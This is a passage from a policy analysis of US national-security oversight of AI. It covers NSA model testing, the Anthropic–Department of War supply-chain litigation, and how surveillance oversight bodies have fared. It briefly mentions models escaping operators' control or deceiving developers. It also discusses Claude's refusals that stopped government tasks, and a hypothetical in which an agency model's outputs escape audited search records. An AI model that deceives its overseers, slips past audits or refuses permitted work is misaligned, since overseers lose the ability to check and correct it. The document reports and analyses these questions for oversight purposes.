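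The voluntary accord could bring outside auditors into the companies a year before Illinois requires them, but a company that dislikes an audit can leave the accord. The Illinois law prohibits financial ties between a developer and its auditor, requires publication and lets the attorney general sue.

### Models that only the government gets

The June order does little for the defence version in the example. Its access window runs until a developer releases a model to other partners, and a model built for one agency has no such release. The NSA could still measure how well the model hacks, and the agency would learn what it had bought, but the order doesn't require anyone to test whether the model might escape its operators' control.

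Whether the accord covers such models is not publicly settled. Internal controls and board oversight sound like company-wide duties, which would include government work. An auditor would still need clearance and the agency's consent to examine a version on a classified network. Faisal reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He could presumably help auditors get that access, but he also leads the agencies that would use many of the models.

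For now, SB 53 probably requires more safety work on a government-only model than either federal document does. The developer must follow its own published framework and report certain injuries, unless a contract or federal law prevents it. The federal documents involve people who could see the model, but they impose no comparable duty.

### What the NSA adds to testing, and what it hides

Part of the case for NSA testing is the agency's expertise. Its staff know how governments attack networks, and they can test a model against vulnerabilities that no company knows about. Publishing those tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on them. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark gives model review a stronger basis than President Biden's 2023 order did. That seems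 right for hacking, where a secret test run by experts is likely to be better than a public test run by the company selling the model.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, but California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes biological weapons and loss of control. The NSA has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model deceives its developer. The agency may be very good at judging how powerful a model is, but its conflict of interest may make it less reliable in judging who should have it, since the hacking skills that make a model dangerous to release also make it useful to the NSA.

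These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the procedure. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that a developer's employees, most of whom have no clearance, can't tell whether their company is following rules they may not read. Customers can't tell why the government delayed a model. The James Madison Institute warns that any such choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers early sharing with CAISI, which would still give security agencies time to respond.

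Federal secrecy could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If the company relies on the NSA's classified tests instead of its own, it may have less to summarise, and it can redact whatever federal law protects. More thorough government testing could therefore lead to a less detailed public report on a consumer chatbot.

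Early federal access need not trigger a public report either, because giving someone a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. That makes sense if the government only tests the model during the 30 days, but the order does not require this. It leaves the limits on use to the framework, so outsiders can't check whether an agency may use a model in real operations before the developer has published anything about its risks.

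## Anthropic and the Department of War

A developer can try to limit military uses by writing the limits into its contract with the government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for two uses that American law does not clearly forbid. The Department of War, or Defense Department, rejected the limits and barred the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts then reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

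### Two limits that existed only on paper

The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

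Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile every resident of a city, that would presumably have broken the contract, but Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

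The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

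Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

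Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts office. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised so broad an order.

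### The two supply chain laws

On 3 March Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes that Congress aimed mainly at spies and saboteurs. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2011 and, according to Lawfare, stems from an attack in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, which it defines in the same way as the exemption of military computers from the civilian AI rules.

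The newer statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets an agency head bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
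| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

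Michael set out the department's reasons under section 3252 in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company "an operational veto", and that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close here".

### The rulings, issue by issue

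In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statute cover Anthropic? | No | Yes | Partly, because the statutes differ |
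| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Yes |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough | Partly, because only section 4713 has an urgency clause |
| Did the evidence support the exclusion? | No | Yes, there was "ample support" | Largely, though the records were not identical |
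| Were the wider bans lawful? | No | Outside the case | No |

On the first issue, Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The department had told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The designations are distinct, and section 4713 is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require an adversary.

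Section 4713 lists sabotage and malicious functions first, so the dispute is about how far "otherwise manipulate" extends beyond them. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The objection seems right to me, because a limit that a company writes into its contract has little in common with sabotage.

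Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The two courts also described Claude differently. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined the refusals that the government cited most, which happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The two disputed bans were contract terms and could not make Claude Gov refuse anything.

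The majority's worry is still partly reasonable, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, including respect for privacy, and nobody can be certain that a military version would never refuse a lawful order. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was under way at the time. Lin's judgment apparently describes the same episode, but as a question that one Anthropic executive asked a software vendor. It adds that Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

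Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so if opacity were enough, the department could exclude all of its AI suppliers.

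The built-in restrictions matter more for safety policy, because they include a model's trained refusal to help with biological or nuclear weapons. Frontier AI laws encourage such precautions, but the majority counted Claude's restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk. The majority also relied on the failed negotiations, so the ruling does not mean that any refusal justifies an exclusion. A cautious supplier could still conclude that a military model should refuse as little as possible.

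### One set of events, two motives

The two courts disagree most clearly about free speech. Both accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, and they looked at many of the same events.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding and the department had kept doing business with it. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the department acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

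Lin pointed out that the limits had been in force for two years before anyone called Anthropic a risk. The publicity was new, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in April, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

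The courts assigned the burden of proof differently. Katsas asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. When officials have two motives, as they probably did here, who bears the burden can decide the case.

The actions under review also differed. A supplier's refusal to accept a contract term is a plausible reason to keep it out of military systems, but a poor explanation for ordering unrelated agencies and private companies to drop the supplier. Lin considered all of those orders together, and the broader orders made the whole episode look like punishment.

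### Notice and deference

The Constitution generally requires the government to hear from a company before labeling it a security risk, unless the matter is urgent. The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied that the department promptly gave its reasons and then let Anthropic contest them. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received the formal determination on 19 March, 16 days after the document was dated.

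Lin found no urgency, and her judgment shows what an earlier hearing could have achieved. The department had assumed that Anthropic could access a deployed model and shut it down, a mistake Anthropic could have corrected in a letter. The government later dropped the claim and argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes, although the department tests every new version before using it. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

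The courts deferred to the executive to different degrees. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin accepted that the government deserved deference on security, but found nothing specific in the record that warranted it.

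### What remains in force

Both rulings can be in effect at the same time. Lin's judgment set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked the agencies in the case from enforcing the wider bans. The D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 exclusion in place, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic on department work. Contractors can still use Claude in their work for other customers. Neither ruling requires the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

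Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been made public by early December.

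Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment, but it is unclear whether the government has done so. Its earlier appeal, against a temporary order Lin made in March, had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should set the limits?

The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a supplier able to withhold or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

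A commander may need to know at once whether a company's policy on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a drone that finishes its attack after losing radio contact, and the facts may be too secret to share with the company. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The principle that a supplier may restrict military use would also protect restrictions set by other companies. For example, a supplier that opposed an alliance could refuse to let the military use its product to defend an ally.

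Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, especially when it knows the product's faults better than the buyer does. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave". He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so the refusal would leave the military free to use any other product.

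The safety argument supports a ban on autonomous weapons better than a ban on surveillance. A surveillance system could work as designed and still be objectionable, so Anthropic's surveillance ban was at least partly a political judgment about what a democracy should do. Companies may make such judgments about their own products, but technical expertise gives them no special authority on those questions.

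These arguments are compatible as long as the department can refuse to buy a restricted model and Anthropic can refuse to sell an unrestricted one. They conflict when the government penalises Anthropic for refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, a loss that few suppliers would risk over a contract clause. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less sure of what could get them excluded.

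### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" clause excludes only uses that are illegal, and American law has few rules on some of the uses that worried Anthropic.

Commercial data is the clearest example. Surveillance law mostly governs interception and compelled disclosure, so buying data can fall outside it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But many phone apps also collect locations, and data brokers buy and resell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such data. The NSA has acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet use.

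Suppose the department buys a year of location records, without names, for every phone in a city. A model could infer where each phone's owner sleeps and works, match the addresses to public records, and list everyone who attended a protest or visited a particular mosque. Analysts could do this by hand for a few people, but a model could do it for the whole city. If the purchase was lawful and no other rule forbade the analysis, an "any lawful use" clause would allow it, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would prohibit it.

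Constitutional limits might still apply, particularly if officials targeted people for their religion or politics. But people who never learn of the analysis can hardly sue, so in practice the department's own lawyers would decide whether it was lawful. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

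American law has a similar gap on autonomous weapons, because no general statute requires a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's contract would have kept its limit on these weapons even if the department rewrote its own directive on them.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The terms OpenAI published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so changes to the policy also change the limit.

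After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional surveillance of Americans that explicitly covers commercially acquired personal data. This addresses much of the data gap on paper, though it is arguable whether "intentional" covers Americans whose records turn up in a search for someone else. Before that change, Amodei had dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and his own company's limits had the same weakness, since they also depended on the department to follow them.

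The eight companies that agreed by May to supply the department's classified networks presumably accepted some form of the "any lawful use" clause, because Hegseth's January memo required it. Few of their contract terms appear to be public. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept selling to the department. Since June, NSPM-11's contract-termination rule has given suppliers another reason not to insist on limits. As long as the department can buy a comparable model without those limits from a rival, one developer's refusal affects which model the military uses but has little effect on how the military uses AI.

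## Which oversight designs have held up

Because suppliers are in a weak position, most limits on agencies' AI will have to come from overseers who can see classified work. Surveillance agencies have had such overseers for decades. Most of the oversight bodies that lasted had members whom the head of government couldn't easily dismiss. The ones that found the most could examine an agency's own files and systems, but few had both advantages.

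### Judges who approve surveillance in advance

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is well protected from political pressure. The chief justice picks its eleven members from among federal judges, and the president can't remove them. Critics still call the court a rubber stamp, and official data seems to support them, since it approved all 250 of the government's final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025.

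The US Department of Justice also reports what happened to draft applications, which the government must submit at least a week before the final ones. This count covers 257 drafts, including some for physical searches. The judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. The government often rewrites or withdraws a draft after hearing the court's concerns, so the court refuses hardly any final applications. The draft count doesn't prove that the judges are strict, since some of the changes may have been trivial.

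Individual refusals are more informative. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) describes one from February 2025. The government wanted to use Section 702 to collect intelligence on the international drug trade, but the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out the stricter standard that applies to information about Americans. The court refused, then approved the procedures in April after the government amended them.

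A judge can assess only what an agency presents. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. He had the FBI's files and could interview its staff, while the judges had only the FBI's account.

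Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint *amici curiae*, outside experts who can argue for privacy or explain technology in cases where it would otherwise hear only from the government. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes a case in which they helped change FBI practice. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It favoured the amici's proposal that agents write down a reason before reading the results, and the FBI adopted the rule the next year.

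The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's amici, outside experts who advise it, proposed that FBI agents explain in writing why they needed to view the results of searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The FBI at first let agents pick a reason from a drop-down menu. In 2021 the court questioned whether this counted as a written explanation, and the FBI made agents type one. The amici's proposal worked, but only because the court came back to it. Amici can't open a case themselves, and the court largely decides when to hear from them.

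The court's weakness is that a government can bypass it, as happened after 2001, or keep its rulings secret past the deadline, as in 2026.

### Overseers a president can dismiss

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can examine classified counterterrorism programmes but can't order an agency to do anything. By law it has five members with six-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. In January 2014 it concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and an appeals court agreed more than a year later.

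The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was fragile even before 2025. Congress made it independent in 2007, but presidents and the Senate left it without members until 2012. In January 2025 the White House emailed Democratic members asking them to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they didn't, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

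Two of the three fired members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, reasoning that unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order in July. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

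The two privacy board members have a weak case after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for Trump. Express statutory protection against removal did not keep the trade commissioner in office, and the privacy board's statute has no such protection. Judge Walton had to infer it from the board's purpose.

PCLOB's remaining Republican member and its staff kept working, and in 2026 they published a report on Section 702. They found that the government's use of the wider definition of "provider" had "remained circumscribed". This finding is useful because outsiders can't check the Justice Department's promise to use the definition narrowly. But a board with one member can't produce a dissent. In 2023 the board split three to two over Section 702, and the majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans.

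Inspectors general work inside departments. They have a legal right to the department's records, and they report to Congress as well as to the department's head, but their recommendations aren't binding. Trump dismissed about 17 of them on 24 January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required.

That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. She reasoned that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again. A notice requirement therefore delays a determined president by a month at most.

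The inspector general offices remained in place after their heads left or were dismissed. The Justice Department's inspector general wasn't among those dismissed, but he left in 2025. That October, under an acting head, his office published the review of the FBI's searches that Congress had ordered in the 2024 law renewing Section 702. A president can replace an official more easily than stop a report that a statute requires, at least while the office still has staff to write it.

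### Canada and the Netherlands

Both countries have one body approve operations and another inspect them. Britain's commissioners and Germany's Control Council each do both jobs. The American Data Protection Review Court can issue decisions that bind agencies, but it hears only individual complaints.

Canada created two oversight bodies in 2019. One is the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect, including those for foreign signals intelligence. The commissioner decides whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable and publishes redacted decisions. He has approved most authorisations but refused parts of some.

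Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine the security work of any federal department and see everything except cabinet confidences. It found that CSIS, the country's security intelligence service, was applying the rules on bulk datasets in a way that didn't match the statute. The Intelligence Commissioner approves categories of datasets in advance, so he was poorly placed to notice how officers handled them afterwards. The agency can only recommend changes, and neither body has yet faced a government that wanted to abolish it.

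The Dutch bodies have faced more pressure. Since 2018, the TIB, a three-member committee with at least two former judges, has reviewed ministers' approvals of hacking, interception and similar powers. If it finds an approval unlawful, the intelligence agency can't go ahead. The older CTIVD inspects the agencies' work and handles complaints. In June 2022, after a complaint from the campaign group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the agencies to delete five bulk datasets they had kept too long.

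The agencies complained that the TIB was too slow and strict for operations against foreign hackers, who can move to a new server within hours. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, lets the agencies follow such a target without getting the TIB's approval for each move. In return, the CTIVD can halt some operations while they are running. Binding decisions by either body can now be appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plans for the law.

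Hubert had a point, because the TIB saw every request, whereas an inspector has to notice a bad operation before stopping it. But trading a looser advance check for a stronger inspector is defensible for hacking, where an approval can be out of date the same day. The Dutch government made both changes in the same law, which is better than what happened to the American privacy board.

### Did the FBI really search less?

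The best measured change in American surveillance oversight is the fall in the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The government's figures run from December to November:

| Year | Reported searches | What the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | Each search term once |
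| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

More than half of the searches counted in 2021 were made to find possible victims of foreign hackers. The FBI's systems also included Section 702 data in every search unless an agent opted out, so some agents searched it without knowing. In mid-2021 the FBI reversed that default and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. The number of searches fell by roughly 94% in 2022, using the same counting method.

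The new counting method cut the 2022 figure by about 40% without any drop in searches, so comparing 2021 with 2025 directly is misleading. Under the new method, the count fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. The count doesn't measure how many people were searched for, because one American may have a name, two phone numbers and several email addresses. The FBI also counts every term in a batch as a search for an American if any one of them relates to an American.

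FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans had their largest percentage drop under the new counting method in 2024, when Congress made prior approval compulsory. The FBI went further than the law required by accepting approval only from lawyers. The number of searches rose by about a third in 2025 but stayed far below the 2023 level.

The recorded searches also complied with the rules more often. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) reports that department lawyers reviewed 9,089 of them from the year after the 2024 law and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Of those, 68 failed the basic legal standard, 37 of them only because of typing errors. In 18 cases, the agent didn't have enough facts to justify the search. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgments and did not reassess the searches.

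But the reviewers could only check searches that the FBI had recorded. In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned of a filter that let agents open a foreign target's messages and pick out particular people who had been in contact with the target. The FBI hadn't treated this as searching, so nobody had counted or audited it, and agents probably hadn't sought approval. The lawyers took months to decide whether using the filter was a search, and the FBI didn't switch the filter off until early 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* concludes that the true numbers of searches for 2024 and 2025 are unknown.

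The filter's purpose was to find one person's messages among thousands, which is what the rules on searches govern. The FBI could reply that its agents were already allowed to read the target's messages, so the filter only saved them time, but that is a weak defense given the filter's purpose. The surveillance court's secret ruling of March 2026 told agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools", according to talking points quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The NSA and CIA have also been using similar tools, according to the Brennan Center, which cites press reports.

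The fall in searches is probably real, since much of it followed changes that made careless searching harder, but its size since 2024 is unknown. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they feared that agents were now skipping searches they ought to run. Just Security argues that the courts could handle a warrant rule with only a few thousand searches a year, though the government used to argue that such a rule would overwhelm them.

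The FBI's internal audit office has held up less well than the statistics. The attorney general authorised it in 2020, and it has always had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 staff learned that the office would lose its separate status and its senior post, and its head resigned the next month.

### What an expiry date wins

Section 702's renewals show that a sunset clause can work unevenly. Congress renewed the law in 2012 without reforms. In 2018 it required separate rules for searches, a record of each search for an American, and a court order before the FBI could read the results of certain searches made purely for criminal investigations. In 2024 it added approvals and audits, but a proposed warrant requirement failed in the House by a single vote.

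Some of these gains had little effect in practice. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order for certain searches. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several searches that needed it. In 2024 Congress replaced the requirement with a near-total ban on such searches.

Letting surveillance powers lapse has achieved less than renewing them. When Section 215 expired in 2020, the government fell back on a narrower law from 1998 but kept the old power for investigations that had already begun. Section 702's lapse didn't stop collection either. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected companies' legal challenges to fail.

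The 2024 law also set an end date for one of its own safeguards, the Justice Department's duty to audit every recorded search for an American. That duty ended by 20 April 2026, less than eight weeks before Section 702 lapsed and almost a year before the collection is due to stop. The department may have continued the audits voluntarily, as the inspector general had urged. Still, a legislature that wants a sunset to restrain an agency should keep the safeguards in force until after the power ends.

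The surveillance court's yearly approval may be a more effective deadline than the debate in Congress every few years. Both the 2018 ruling on the FBI's searches and the 2026 ruling on filters came when the government needed a new certification. The judges had compliance reports and could demand specific changes, whereas members of Congress argued about the whole programme, often without seeing the evidence.

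### Who could test a classified model?

Oversight of AI could run into the same problem as the filter. Surveillance law defines a search of this data as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications. Suppose an agency's model reads every message from a foreign target. An analyst asks it who else seems important, and it describes an American whose name the analyst never typed. It is arguable whether that counts as a search, and if the agency decides it doesn't, the model's work could be left out of the records that auditors check.

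Testing the model by itself would miss this. An overseer would need the version the agency uses, with its instructions and connected databases and tools. The overseer would also need logs of real use, permission to run tests on the classified network, and staff who know how to make a model misbehave. Somebody also has to be able to stop the deployment if the results are bad.

No American body combines the access, technical skill and independence needed to oversee national security uses of AI. The surveillance court could appoint a technical expert, but only for a question that comes before it. Inspectors general can demand the logs, but most of their staff are auditors, lawyers and investigators. The NSA has the technical skill, but it is also a customer for AI models. A developer knows its model best but may be unable to see what happens after delivery, as Anthropic was with Claude Gov.

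Among oversight designs for military systems, the Pentagon's operational test office came closest to holding up. Congress created it in 1983 so that people independent of a weapon's buyers would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. A major weapon generally can't go into full production until the office has reported. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual, which the office had prepared, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

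Less than six months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, since the armed services run tests too, but Congress wanted a separate office because the services want their own programmes to succeed. The office still has a legal duty to test, now with about half the staff, and the Senate's 2027 defence bill would also have it examine autonomous weapons.

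A few review bodies have started to examine agencies' use of AI. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that the FBI had trouble telling whether products it bought contained AI, because suppliers didn't always disclose it. This hinders oversight, since an agency can't show inspectors models it can't list. The American privacy board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, six months before it lost its quorum. Canada's review agency, which has the legal access to do a proper review, began a study in early 2026 of how security agencies use and govern AI.

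The Dutch and Canadian inspectors seem the better examples to follow for AI, because a model's behaviour depends on how people use it, and a judge who approves it in advance can't see that use. Advance approval is still useful before a high-risk deployment, when stopping is easy. The table compares the main designs, all of which rest on statute.

| Design and start date | Appointment and removal | Access to secrets | Binding power | Technical staff | Public reporting | Under pressure |
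|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court, 1978 | Chief justice picks judges; president can't remove them | What the government files | Yes | Few; can appoint experts | Opinions, after declassification | Bypassed after 2001; 2026 ruling still secret |
| Amici, 2015 | Court chooses them | What the case requires | No | Some are technical experts | None of their own | Depend on the court's invitation |
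| US privacy board, independent since 2007 | President and Senate; president removed three | Wide | No | Small staff | Yes | Lost its quorum in 2025 |
| US inspectors general, 1978 | Mostly president and Senate; president can remove with notice | Wide | No | Varies | Yes | About 17 dismissed; offices continued |
| Canada's commissioner, 2019 | Cabinet appoints a retired judge; removal only for cause | The minister's file | Yes | Small office | Redacted decisions | No serious test yet |
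| Canada's review agency, 2019 | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders; removal only for cause | All but cabinet confidences | No | Some | Yes | No serious test yet |
| Dutch TIB, 2018 | Parliament nominates, government appoints | The agency's request | Yes | One expert member | Yearly report | Lost some advance checks in 2024 |
| Dutch CTIVD, 2002 | Parliament nominates, government appoints | Agencies' systems and files | On complaints; on some operations since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Gained power in 2024 |
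| Pentagon test office, 1983 | President and Senate; president can remove | Military test data | Limited; its report must precede full production | Yes, but much reduced | Yearly report | Lost about half its staff in 2025 |
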